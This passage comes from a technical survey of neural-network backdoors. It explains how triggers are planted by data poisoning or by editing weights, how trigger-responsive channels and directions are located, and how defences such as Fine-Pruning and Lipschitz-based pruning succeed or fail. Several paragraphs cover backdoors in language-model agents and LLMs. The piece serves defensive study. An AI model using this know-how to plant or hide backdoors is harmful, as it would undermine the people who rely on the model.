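Hong and colleagues edited weights throughout the network instead of replacing one isolated path. Their backdoors succeeded on at least 96% of triggered images and reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points on most tasks. The attack needed as few as 50 sample images, whereas poisoning required at least 1,000 altered training samples for a comparable success rate.

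Researchers disagree about how durable such edits are. After five more epochs (passes through the data) of training on clean images, the edited backdoors of Hong and colleagues still succeeded on 88% to 100% of triggered images, usually a few percentage points more than backdoors made by data poisoning. In a test by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, however, an edited backdoor vanished after a single epoch, while a poisoned one faded slowly. Hong and colleagues had designed their edits to withstand further training and kept the network on the same task, whereas Bober-Irizar and colleagues used their own version of the attack and moved the network from German to Belgian traffic signs, which probably changed the weights more.

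Two studies from November 2026 report very small edits in other kinds of models. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft edited fewer than ten neurons in a language-model agent. A detector caught 91.4% of the altered test models, with a false-positive rate of 9.7%. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that changing as little as 0.0003% of the weights could add a backdoor to vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. An AI agent that inspected the weights identified every altered model without a false alarm.

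### Why poisoned backdoors may be less compact

These backdoors prove that a few units can be enough to carry a backdoor. They don't prove that a poisoned network normally stores its backdoor in a few units, because the people who inserted them deliberately made them small, and ordinary training isn't designed to do that.

Suppose again that a stop sign produces a logit of 9 for "stop" and 4 for "speed limit", and that the trigger raises the "speed limit" logit to 10. One feature map could add all 6 points, or 60 maps could add 0.1 each. The prediction and the loss are the same in both cases, so minimizing the loss does not favor the single map. A defender could remove the backdoor from the first network by disabling one map, but would have to disable eleven maps in the second before "stop" had the higher logit again.

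Gradient descent can easily produce a backdoor spread across many feature maps, because it strengthens the connections from all trigger-detecting maps at once. How widely the backdoor spreads depends on how many maps already respond to the trigger.

A failed experiment by Liu, Ma and colleagues suggests that this number can be large. Before they settled on computing the trigger, they tried an arbitrary one, such as a company logo. They looked for neurons in the trained face recogniser whose activations changed when they added the logo, then strengthened the connections from those neurons to the output. The attack succeeded on only 64% of triggered images, and clean accuracy was 65%. They concluded that many neurons often respond to an arbitrary trigger, but that none has a strong effect on the output. Poisoned networks may start from a similar position, because poisoners also usually choose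 their triggers freely. But unlike this face recogniser, they train on the trigger, which can build new detectors for it, as seems to have happened in the digit networks of Gu and colleagues.

The number of weights changed when a backdoor is added does not show how many of them encode the trigger. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) compares two ways of putting the same backdoor into a ResNet-18 image classifier. Direct editing by a language model changed 0.75% of the weights, while fine-tuning on poisoned data changed more than 99.99%. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 90.5% and 90.7% respectively. The earlier training on clean data had also changed every weight. Training makes small adjustments to nearly all weights, and most of those made during fine-tuning may have nothing to do with the trigger.

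Changing only a few weights does not guarantee a well-isolated backdoor either. Another language model achieved the same 100% success rate in the same classifier with about a third as many changes, but clean accuracy fell to 69.5%, so the classifier evidently also relied on the edited weights for ordinary images.

Hong and colleagues compared poisoned and edited backdoors more directly. They disabled the filters that were least active on clean images until accuracy had fallen by 5%, then measured how often each backdoor still succeeded on triggered images. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the poisoned backdoors succeeded on 69% to 80% of these images and the edited ones on 89% to 96%. On CIFAR-10 the order was reversed, with 93% to 98% for the poisoned backdoors and 81% to 90% for the edited ones. A defender therefore cannot assume that a method tested on edited backdoors will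 work equally well on poisoned ones, even when the network and the trigger are the same.

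## Which feature maps respond to the trigger

Researchers know which channels carry a backdoor if they inserted it by hand, but they have to find those channels by experiment if the network learned the backdoor from poisoned data. The most direct way is to give the network the same image with and without the trigger and compare the activations in each channel.

### Trigger-activated change

Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, named the result of this comparison trigger-activated change (TAC). For channel $k$ of layer $l$ and a set of test images $D$, they define it as

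$$\text{TAC}_k^{(l)}(D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \left\| F_k^{(l)}(x) - F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x)) \right\|_2$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's feature map for the image $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger. The double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared differences between corresponding values in the two maps. If a two-by-two map is all zeros for the clean image and contains 0, 0, 3 and 4 for the triggered one, the result is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$. Averaging over the images gives one number per channel.

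*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a signed version, the average of the triggered activation minus the clean one. The sign shows whether the trigger raises or lowers a unit's activation on average, but opposite changes on different images cancel out. If a unit's activation rises by 5 on half the images and falls by 5 on the other half, its signed change is 0, while its change by the first definition is 5.

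A large TAC doesn't always mean that a channel matters. By the first definition, a change of 1 at every position gives a TAC of 32 in a 32-by-32 map but only 4 in a 4-by-4 map, so comparisons between layers can mislead. Comparisons within a layer can also mislead. In a network with ReLU, multiplying a filter and its bias by ten and dividing the weights applied to its map by ten would leave the outputs the same but make that channel's TAC ten times as large.

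Calculating TAC requires the trigger, which defenders generally don't have. Researchers who planted the backdoor themselves use TAC to check whether a defence has picked out the right channels.

### From a feature map to the wrong label

Suppose a network averages each feature map in its last convolutional layer and computes the logits as weighted sums of these averages. One four-by-four map contains only zeros for a clean stop sign. When the sign has a sticker on it, the map contains 96 at the sticker's position and zeros elsewhere, so its average rises from 0 to 6. If every other map stays the same and the weight from this map to the "speed limit" logit is 1.5, the sticker raises that logit by 9.

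| Input | Map average | "Speed limit" logit | "Stop" logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sign | 0 | 1 | 8 | stop |
| Sign with sticker | 6 | 1 + 1.5 × 6 = 10 | 8 | speed limit |
| Sign with sticker, channel silenced | 0 | 1 | 8 | stop |

Silencing the channel undoes the backdoor and leaves the clean prediction alone, because the map was already at zero for the clean sign.

Real triggers usually change many maps. If $\Delta_k$ is the signed change in the average of map $k$, and $w_{t,k}$ and $w_{c,k}$ are its weights to the target logit $z_t$ and the true class's logit $z_c$, the target overtakes the true class when

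$$\sum_k (w_{t,k} - w_{c,k})\,\Delta_k > z_c - z_t$$

with the logits on the right taken from the clean image. In the example, the left side is 9 and the right side is 7. A map can contribute by raising the target logit or by lowering the true one. This is why Iwahana and colleagues concentrate on the last hidden layer, the one just before the logits. Units that respond to the trigger may appear in any earlier layer, but their effects pass through the network and accumulate there.

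The formula also distinguishes maps that only respond to the trigger from maps that also affect the logits. A second map might rise by 6 in response to the sticker but have zero weight to both logits. It would have the same TAC as the first map, so a defender who picked channels by TAC alone would remove both, even though silencing the second would not change either logit.

The reverse error is also possible. Suppose two maps each rise by 6 and each have a weight of 1.5 to the target logit, raising it from 1 to 19. Silencing either map lowers the logit to 10, still above 8, so the prediction stays wrong. Testing the maps one at a time would suggest that neither matters, although together they cause the error.

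To test whether a backdoor depends on a set of channels, researchers can remove those channels' response to the trigger and check whether the network classifies triggered images correctly again. They can also add that response to clean images to test whether it is enough to make the network predict the target label.

### Inside the BadNets networks

Gu and colleagues examined the filters of their backdoored networks before anyone had defined TAC. For digit recognition, they showed the first-layer filters of two networks trained on the all-to-all attack, one with the single-pixel trigger and one with the pattern trigger. Both networks appeared to have filters dedicated to the trigger.

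A dedicated filter makes sense for this task because the trigger always looks the same and sits in the same dark corner. A five-by-five filter covers a single pixel at no more than 25 of the 576 positions in a first-layer map, so the response is confined to a small area. The filter works the same way everywhere in the image, but the later fully connected layer has a separate weight for each position in its input maps, so it can respond differently to a bright dot in the corner than to one in the middle of a digit.

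Gu and colleagues inferred from the appearance of the filters alone that a few units in the deeper layers would represent the trigger, and they looked for such units in the traffic-sign network.

That network has 96 filters in its first layer, each seven by seven pixels, and the researchers found none visibly dedicated to the trigger. They think this is partly because the signs, and therefore the stickers, appear at many sizes and angles. A sticker might be 40 pixels wide on a nearby sign and five on a distant one. A seven-pixel filter would cover all of the small sticker, but only an edge or a patch of plain yellow on the large one. The network needs filters for edges and yellow areas anyway, since American warning signs are yellow. Gu and colleagues suggest the network may build its trigger detector over several layers, as it does for ordinary objects.

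The last of the five convolutional layers has 256 channels. Gu and colleagues averaged its activations over clean images and over triggered ones, then took the difference between the two averages. Three groups of units were active only when the trigger was present, and the other units seemed unaffected. Later researchers also found units dedicated to the trigger in a backdoored face recogniser.

The averages are better evidence that some units are silent on clean images than that others are unaffected by the trigger. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a unit whose clean average is close to zero must be nearly silent on most clean images. But a unit's average could stay the same even if its activation rises on some triggered images and falls on others. That possibility matters here because Gu and colleagues had trained this network to give triggered signs a random wrong label, so it had to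 combine the trigger with the sign's true class.

### The Swedish traffic-sign test

Gu and colleagues then tested whether these units still had an effect after a user adapted the network to Swedish signs. The user keeps all the convolutional layers and retrains the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images. The new network has five classes instead of three, so the attacker's original labels no longer apply, and the attack succeeds if it lowers accuracy on signs with the trigger.

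The baseline was a network adapted in the same way from an honestly trained American one. In other versions, the weights leading into the three groups of trigger units were multiplied before the user's retraining.

| Network after retraining | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
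| Backdoored, trigger units × 10 | 71.3% | 49.7% | 21.6 |
| Backdoored, trigger units × 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |
| Backdoored, trigger units × 50 | 62.4% | 34.3% | 28.1 |
| Backdoored, trigger units × 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% | 28.6 |

Without amplification, the trigger reduced the backdoored network's accuracy by an average of 10.8 points more than the honest network's, but the results varied widely between classes. On warning signs, accuracy fell by 22.6 points in the backdoored network and 17.3 in the honest one, so most of the backdoored network's loss probably came from the trigger covering part of the sign. On mandatory signs, accuracy fell by 22.3 and 4.8 points respectively, which is much clearer evidence of a backdoor.

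The same units responded to the trigger on Swedish signs, as expected, since the user had not changed the layers that contain them. The new layers were also sensitive to the trigger, even though their training data contained no triggered images. This is probably because gradient descent barely changes the weights leading out of units that are nearly silent on the training images, so these weights would stay close to their random starting values. When the trigger activates these units, they would send an essentially random disturbance towards the logits, causing errors without favouring a label the attacker had chosen.

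The researchers also amplified these units, which adds causal evidence because it shows the effect of changing them. Multiplying the units' incoming weights by 20 reduced accuracy by another 16.5 points on triggered signs but by only 6.6 on clean ones. This difference matters more than either loss alone, since amplifying any set of units twentyfold might damage a network. Beyond a factor of 50, the difference hardly grew, and the network mainly became less accurate on both kinds of sign.

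Amplifying the units can cause losses on clean images even if the units were inactive on those images before. A ReLU unit outputs zero whenever its weighted sum plus its bias is below zero, as with a weighted sum of 1 and a bias of −3. If an attacker multiplies the weights by 20 and leaves the bias alone, the total becomes 17 and the unit activates on a clean image. The units may also have been slightly active on some clean Swedish signs from the start, in which case amplification would have strengthened that activity.

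### How many channels carry the trigger

Zheng and colleagues measured TAC in every layer of a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 images poisoned in the style of BadNets, with one target label for all triggered images. In some layers, a few channels had far higher TAC than the rest, which agrees with what Gu and colleagues saw in the traffic-sign network. But the result comes from one fixed, visible trigger, and high TAC alone doesn't prove that those channels cause the wrong label. Zheng and colleagues also found that TAC correlates with a measure of channel sensitivity calculated from the weights alone.

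Iwahana and colleagues tested a wider range of triggers on ResNet-18. They looked for the smallest single change to the last hidden layer that would move every clean image in a reference set into the target class. They expected this change to resemble the one the trigger causes, because triggers force the target label while changing the image only slightly. The two changes were strongly correlated. In one experiment, they used the estimated change to choose which channels to prune, with a pruning ratio of 20%. They also tried fine-tuning the pruned networks on clean images.

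The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Before pruning, every rate was at least 97%. Lira, the only attack in the table that earlier sections did not cover, uses a faint trigger that the attacker optimises during training.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, pruned | CIFAR-10, pruned and fine-tuned | GTSRB, pruned | GTSRB, pruned and fine-tuned |
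|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 37.7% | 100.0% | 0.3% | 98.8% |
| Trojan (patch) | 69.9% | 97.9% | 45.7% | 99.2% |
| Blended image | 43.6% | 41.6% | 56.1% | 81.1% |
| WaNet (warp) | 37.0% | 20.2% | 70.0% | 47.0% |
| Per-image trigger | 0.3% | 1.5% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| Lira | 87.6% | 26.0% | 6.5% | 14.0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 47.9% | 35.0% | 58.7% |

Pruning a fifth of the channels was enough to remove the backdoor for the per-image trigger on CIFAR-10 and for BadNets on GTSRB, but in most other cases a substantial part of the backdoor remained. This suggests that those backdoors depended on more than a few channels or that the estimate ranked the channels incorrectly. Clean accuracy fell by three points on average on CIFAR-10 and by less than half a point on GTSRB, so the pruned channels were mostly unnecessary for the ordinary task.

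No attack is clearly compact across datasets. Lira's backdoor survived pruning almost intact on CIFAR-10 but nearly disappeared on GTSRB, while WaNet's survived better on GTSRB. How widely a backdoor spreads across channels may therefore depend on the dataset and training run as well as the trigger. The rates alone can't confirm this, because a backdoor could also survive if the estimate missed its main channels.

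After pruning, fine-tuning raised the BadNets backdoor's attack success rate on GTSRB from 0.3% to 98.8%. The fine-tuning images contained no triggers, so they could not have taught the network the association from scratch. Presumably, parts of the network that survived pruning still responded to the patch, and fine-tuning restored a path from them to the target logit.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps. It divides the image into square patches and represents each as a token, a long list of numbers. The network bases its prediction on an extra token, called the class token, which collects information from the whole image. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. The layer adds their outputs to a running total for each token, called the residual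 stream.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) points out that features in a transformer need not line up with individual numbers in the residual stream. A trigger might slightly change hundreds of these numbers in a consistent pattern. Each number, followed across all the patches, gives a grid that can be treated as a feature map, but looking for a few maps with unusually high TAC would miss such a trigger.

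They therefore measured the whole pattern. At each layer, they subtracted the clean image's activations from the triggered image's and averaged the differences over many pairs. The result is one long vector containing the signed TAC of every activation. They did this for the class token alone and for all tokens together, in published 12-layer backdoored transformers. Then they ran both causal tests, adding the vector to clean images and subtracting it from triggered ones.

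For each of the 33 models with an attack success rate of at least 90%, the researchers took the vector from the layer where the effect increased most. Adding it to all tokens sent 93.7% of clean images to the target class on average. Subtracting it from triggered images raised robust accuracy from 2.1% to 53.8%. When they changed only the class token, the figures were 67.6% and 21.3%, so much of the trigger's effect seems to depend on the other tokens. When they instead removed the vector's direction from the weights, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%.

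The results by layer depended on the trigger:

- For fixed triggers, such as patches and blended images, adding the vector to all tokens worked best in the earliest layers. At that point each token still holds its own part of the trigger, and the network has not combined them.
- For warps and per-image triggers, the same intervention was weaker in the early layers, because no single average pattern matches a trigger that varies between images.
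- With the class token alone, the vector generally had little effect in the early layers. The attack success rate then rose sharply within two or three layers, at a depth that depended on the attack.

Success in the early layers with fixed triggers doesn't show that those layers detect anything, because adding the average change to every token there is almost the same as putting the trigger into the image. A change in the class token is more informative because it means that the network has gathered the trigger's effect in the token it uses to make its prediction.

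The faint triggers reached the class token in earlier layers than the visible ones. SSBA, which hides a string of data in the image, did so around layer 5 or 6 on three datasets and at two poisoning rates. Karayalçin and colleagues explain that a faint trigger covering the whole image leaves traces that the network can detect in each token separately, whereas a fixed trigger requires a different detector for each position. Two other types of transformer showed a similar contrast. In these, the triggers acted through the class token, or through an average of the tokens in the model without one. A patch did so only in the last few layers, while a warp did so from about the middle layers.

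A trigger can change what individual attention heads respond to. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compares two fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model trained on images and text. One was fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images and the other on images poisoned in the style of BadNets. An algorithm then described in words what each attention head responds to. When the trigger was present, the descriptions changed substantially for some heads in the backdoored model but stayed mostly the same in the clean one.

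Visible and faint triggers also affect attention differently. *DetectViT* (2026) reports that a prominent trigger patch makes all heads in a layer attend to the same region, although they normally attend to different things. When a faint trigger is spread over the image, some heads attend to nearly all the patches containing it, while others concentrate on the few patches where it is strongest. These observations only show where the heads attend, and a head can attend to the trigger without affecting the label.

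Studies of language models have gone further in separating detection of the trigger from control of the output. *LLM Forensics* (2026) first identifies features that respond selectively to a trigger, then changes them to see whether the model's behaviour changes. It works on the assumption that some features will distinguish triggered inputs well but be hard to use for controlling the output.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) uses activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of a model into another and observing the effect on the output. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose backdoor makes them switch language, the trigger's representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Some of the attention heads involved also process ordinary French and German, unlike the units in the traffic-sign network, which were inactive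 without the trigger. Disabling these heads could therefore damage the model's use of those languages.

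## Pruning feature maps that stay silent on clean images

Calculating trigger-activated change requires measuring each channel's activation with and without the trigger. A defender who has only clean images can measure only the activation without it. That may be enough if the backdoor resembles the one in Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network, where the units that responded to the sticker were almost inactive without it. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) introduced the first defence based on this idea. It removes the channels that clean images barely activate, in the hope that these include the ones that encode the backdoor.

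### Pruning from the quietest channel up

The defender runs the network on clean validation images and records each channel's average activation. They prune the channel with the lowest average, measure the accuracy on the same images, prune the next lowest, and continue until the accuracy falls below a preset threshold. This requires no training and no knowledge of the trigger. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because features are sparsely encoded there and removing a channel has more effect than in earlier layers.

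As they pruned, they saw roughly three phases. A made-up layer of four channels shows how these come about.

| Channel | Average on clean images | Average on triggered images | Effect of pruning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | None |
| B | 0.1 | 6.0 | Attack success falls |
| C | 1.4 | 1.4 | Clean accuracy falls |
| D | 3.0 | 2.8 | Clean accuracy falls further |

The first channels pruned, like A, respond to neither clean nor triggered images, so removing them changes nothing. Pruning then reaches channels like B, which respond to the trigger but barely to clean images. Removing these lowers the attack success rate while clean accuracy holds. Finally, pruning reaches channels that the ordinary task needs, and the defender stops when clean accuracy drops.

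The defender sees only the clean accuracy column. Clean accuracy stays flat through the first two phases, so the defender can't tell from it when the backdoor is gone and has to keep pruning until it starts to drop. This works if every important backdoor channel is less active on clean images than the channels needed to classify them.

Average activation is also a crude measure of whether a channel is silent. A channel that reaches 5 on one clean image in a hundred and 0 on the rest averages 0.05, so it ranks below B in the table even though some class may depend on it. The accuracy threshold doesn't fully protect such a channel when there are many classes. The face recogniser that Liu and colleagues tested was trained on 1,283 people, so a 4% loss of accuracy could in principle mean that it no longer recognised about 50 of them.

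### Results on faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three backdoored networks modelled on earlier attacks. The face recogniser identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one target person. The speech recogniser, a convolutional network that classified spoken digits, labelled each digit as the next one up when a certain noise was present. The traffic-sign network misclassified signs with a Post-it note on them.

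In all three, the attack success rate collapsed once pruning had removed between 68% and 82% of the last convolutional layer. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point. In a layer with 256 channels, this would mean removing between 174 and 210 channels.

The backdoor may have occupied far fewer channels than that. Most of those removed may have been like A, silent on every image, and the defender had to remove them first only because they were even less active on clean images than the backdoor channels. The sharp collapse doesn't prove that the backdoor was in only one or two channels either, because a series of small reductions in the target logit can have no visible effect until the last one changes the predicted class.

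Pruning until clean accuracy had fallen by just over 4% cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs.

The attack success rate on traffic signs is harder to reduce because any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. Liu and colleagues calculated it as $1 - A_{trig}/A_{clean}$, where $A_{trig}$ and $A_{clean}$ are the accuracies on signs with and without the Post-it note. Even a network with no backdoor would have a rate above zero, because the note hides part of the sign. By this formula, the network that Gu and colleagues trained without a backdoor would have a rate of about 9% with the yellow square.

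### Why fine-tuning alone can fail

A defender with clean data and some computing power could fine-tune the network instead of pruning it. Fine-tuning AlexNet, the architecture used by the speech network, took less than an hour, compared with more than six days to train it from scratch.

The trouble is that clean data may never reach the backdoor. Consider a ReLU unit with output $h = \max(0,\, w^\top a + b)$, where $a$ is its input from the previous layer. A weight $v$ connects it to a value $z$ in the next layer. For one training image, the gradients of the loss $L$ are

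$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial h}\, a & \text{if } w^\top a + b > 0 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } w^\top a + b < 0 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\, h$$

If the unit is silent on an image, both gradients are zero. Being silent on every clean image makes a unit easy to prune, but it also means that fine-tuning on clean images by gradient descent changes neither the weights that detect the trigger nor the weight that passes the detection on. For example, a unit that reached 6 on triggered images and had a weight of 1.5 to the target logit would still add 9 to that logit after any amount of clean fine-tuning, provided that its inputs also stayed the same.

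Fine-Pruning removes the silent channels, then fine-tunes the network on clean data to repair the damage to clean accuracy. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The traffic-sign network fits the gradient explanation best, since fine-tuning alone barely affected its backdoor. On speech, fine-tuning alone cut the attack's success rate by less than half, and most of the combined defence's reduction came from pruning first. The combined defence lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points, and on traffic signs it raised accuracy from 84.9% to 87.3%.

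Fine-tuning alone completely removed the face recogniser's backdoor, although its last convolutional layer had channels that clearly responded to the sunglasses and not to clean faces. Liu and colleagues don't explain this. The channels may have been slightly active on some clean faces, which would have let a gradient through. Even if they were silent and so protected from direct changes, fine-tuning also changes other parts of the network. It could have altered the inputs to these channels or strengthened the evidence for the true person until it outweighed their effect on the final label.

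### When clean and triggered images use the same channels

Liu and colleagues then tested the assumption behind their defence. They prepared versions of the three networks in which clean and triggered images activated the same channels of the last convolutional layer. About 16% of that layer's channels were active in the face network, 3% in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network. The backdoors still worked, with success rates of 99.8% on faces, 89.9% on signs and 78.0% on speech.

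Pruning the least active channels no longer worked. On faces, clean accuracy was below 23% by the time attack success dropped. On speech, getting attack success down to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% before. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell while attack success stayed high.

In the four-channel example, suppose channel B averaged 2 on clean images and 8 on triggered ones, and the ordinary task also relied on it. The trigger would still raise B's activation by about 6, but B would now rank above C. The defender would have to prune C before reaching B, and pruning each would reduce clean accuracy.

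Liu and colleagues point out that ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so a network can encode the trigger in how strongly a channel responds rather than in which channels respond. A trigger could also work by suppressing channels that clean images normally activate. Neither mechanism requires a channel that is silent on clean images.

A backdoor can therefore be confined to a few channels and still be impossible to prune without reducing accuracy on clean images. In the face network, about 16% of the last convolutional layer's channels carried that layer's entire contribution to the backdoor, but the network also used those channels to recognise faces. Successful pruning of silent channels is good evidence that the backdoor depended on channels the clean task did not need. If pruning fails, the backdoor may be spread over many channels or concentrated in a few that the clean task also uses.

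Pruning followed by fine-tuning still worked about as well as before, reducing attack success to 0% on faces and speech and to 36.6% on signs. Channels that respond to clean images receive gradients from them, so fine-tuning could change the weights involved in the backdoor.

This explanation doesn't fully account for the speech result either. Fine-tuning without pruning reduced attack success to 0% on faces and 41.9% on signs, close to the results with both methods, but only to 52.0% on speech. If the silent channels were harmless, pruning them from the speech network before fine-tuning should have made little difference, yet the rate fell to 0%. Perhaps pruning went far enough to remove some of the shared channels too, and fine-tuning then rebuilt only their ordinary function.

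A defender doesn't know which kind of backdoor a network has, but for the speech network Fine-Pruning was the better choice against both. Liu and colleagues scored each defence by clean accuracy minus attack success. Fine-Pruning scored 0.968 against the original backdoor and 0.986 against the one with shared channels, while fine-tuning alone scored 0.555 and 0.468. They stressed that Fine-Pruning comes with no guarantee. Fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights, and a network that fits the clean data equally well with its backdoor intact may lie close to them. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, but the defender would then in effect be training from scratch.

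### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still compare new defences with Fine-Pruning, including in models very different from the original ones. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies it to an adapter, a small trainable module in a model that handles images and text. An automatic stopping rule selects the largest pruning ratio between 10% and 95% that keeps performance on clean data within 2.5% of the baseline.

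On image classifiers, recent results depend heavily on the attack. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, count a backdoor as cleared if at most 5% of triggered images still get the target label. Fine-Pruning cleared all 11 networks they trained on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch. They also tested a blended image, reflections and two frequency triggers, all of which alter large parts of the picture. Against these four triggers, Fine-Pruning, plain fine-tuning and a third method based on fine-tuning cleared one case out of 69 in total.

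Pruning removed the BadNets backdoor from all 11 networks, but so did plain fine-tuning. Training on clean data was evidently enough to remove the backdoor, so pruning's success doesn't show that the silent channels carried it. The result also depended on how the networks had been trained. The usual procedure gradually lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. When Xu and colleagues kept the rate constant while training the backdoored networks, with the same trigger and architecture, the same three defences removed BadNets in only 15 of 33 cases, compared with 33 of 33 before.

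Iwahana and colleagues got almost the opposite result for BadNets. In their ResNet-18 experiments, the attacks almost always succeeded before Fine-Pruning. The table gives the success rates afterward.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Trojan (patch) | 2.1% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| Blended image | 14.0% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| WaNet (warp) | 0.8% | 10.8% | 0.2% |
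| Per-image trigger | 0.3% | 75.6% | 0.1% |
| Lira | 0.2% | 8.0% | 0.3% |
| Average | 19.6% | 65.4% | 33.4% |

Most backdoors either disappeared or survived almost untouched, so hardly any individual results were close to the averages. BadNets, the simplest attack and the kind that inspired the defence, survived on all three datasets.

One likely reason is that Iwahana and colleagues pruned only 20% of the channels. The backdoors in the original experiments collapsed when 68% to 82% of channels had been pruned, so pruning 20% may have removed only channels that are silent on every image. That would have left the trigger channels in place, and fine-tuning could not change them. By the same reasoning, where the backdoor did disappear, fine-tuning probably contributed more than pruning. These figures are a fair test of Fine-Pruning at that setting, but they are weak evidence about whether silence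 on clean images is a good way to find backdoor channels.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison, covering 288 combinations of attack, architecture, dataset and poisoning rate. Fine-Pruning's median attack success rate was 29.5% when the defender had two clean images per class, 6.0% with ten and 12.4% with a hundred. At each level, it was lower than the medians of five newer pruning methods, though the paper's own method did better still. Dunnett and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark also found that later pruning methods rarely improved on Fine-Pruning consistently.

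However, the network often still misclassified triggered images after Fine-Pruning. On a scale where zero means full recovery of the true labels, the median score was 66.5 with two images per class, 56.1 with ten and 36.7 with a hundred. With ten images per class, the trigger seldom produced the target label but still caused many errors. This setting also had the largest median loss of clean accuracy, about 6%, compared with 0.4% for a hundred images, so some of its low attack success may reflect general damage to the network.

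Xu and colleagues measured this kind of damage by applying Fine-Pruning to networks with no backdoor. It reduced clean accuracy by 3.8 percentage points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data, and by 0.3 points when the defender had all of it. A loss of accuracy after the defence therefore does not show that pruning has removed channels shared with a backdoor, because Fine-Pruning with few clean images can cause a similar loss in a network without one.

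The defence has transferred poorly to object detectors, which locate and label several things in one picture. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, tested pruning, fine-tuning, the two combined, and a stronger form of fine-tuning. Even the best of these left a median attack success rate of 94.5% on a dataset of everyday objects and 65.3% on one of traffic signs. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) also found that pruning alone had little effect in spiking networks, where the poisoned samples kept their true labels and the trigger was encoded in units that also responded to clean data.

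Similar overlap occurs in ordinary image classifiers. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed the filters of backdoored ResNet-18 networks one at a time and measured how the loss changed on clean images with their true labels and on triggered images with the target label. Some filters mattered only to the backdoor, some only to the clean task and some to neither. Removing others, the hybrid filters, made the network worse at both tasks, although nobody had arranged for the tasks to share channels. In the same study, Fine-Pruning with 1% of the clean data left an average attack success rate of 60% across ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

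A hybrid filter is active on clean images, so a method that prunes the least active filters first will prune it among the last. Some later methods rank channels by how sensitive they are to changes in their input, so they can identify a channel even if it is never silent.

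## Finding and correcting feature maps that react too strongly

A trigger changes an image only slightly but completely changes the network's output. For instance, a three-by-three patch on a CIFAR-10 image covers nine of the 1,024 pixel positions. The network must amplify that small change somewhere between the image and the logits, and several defences look for the channels where this happens. A defender can estimate a channel's sensitivity without knowing the trigger.

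This reasoning applies to the whole network, but not necessarily to any one feature map. If the backdoor is spread over many feature maps, each may react too weakly to stand out. Whether these defences succeed or fail is therefore also evidence of how concentrated backdoors are.

### Estimating sensitivity from the weights

Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), the method of Zheng and colleagues, needs only the network's weights. It measures sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. Formally, the constant of a function $g$ is the smallest number $L$ for which

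$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. Take a filter with weights −1 and 1 at a single position. Lowering the first pixel by 1 and raising the second by 1 is a change of size $\sqrt{2}$, and it raises the output by 2. The ratio is $\sqrt{2}$, and no other change gives a higher one.

For a channel deep inside a network, Zheng and colleagues calculate an upper bound instead of the exact constant. For channel $k$ of layer $l$, the bound is

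$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \le \|w_k^{(l)}\|_{\text{Lip}} \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

Here $w_k^{(l)}$ contains the weights leading into the channel, and the spectral norm $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the largest factor by which layer $i$ can stretch a change in its input. ReLU never enlarges a change, so it adds no factor. If two earlier layers can stretch a change by factors of 2 and 3, and the channel's own weights by a factor of 5, the bound is $2 \times 3 \times 5 = 30$.

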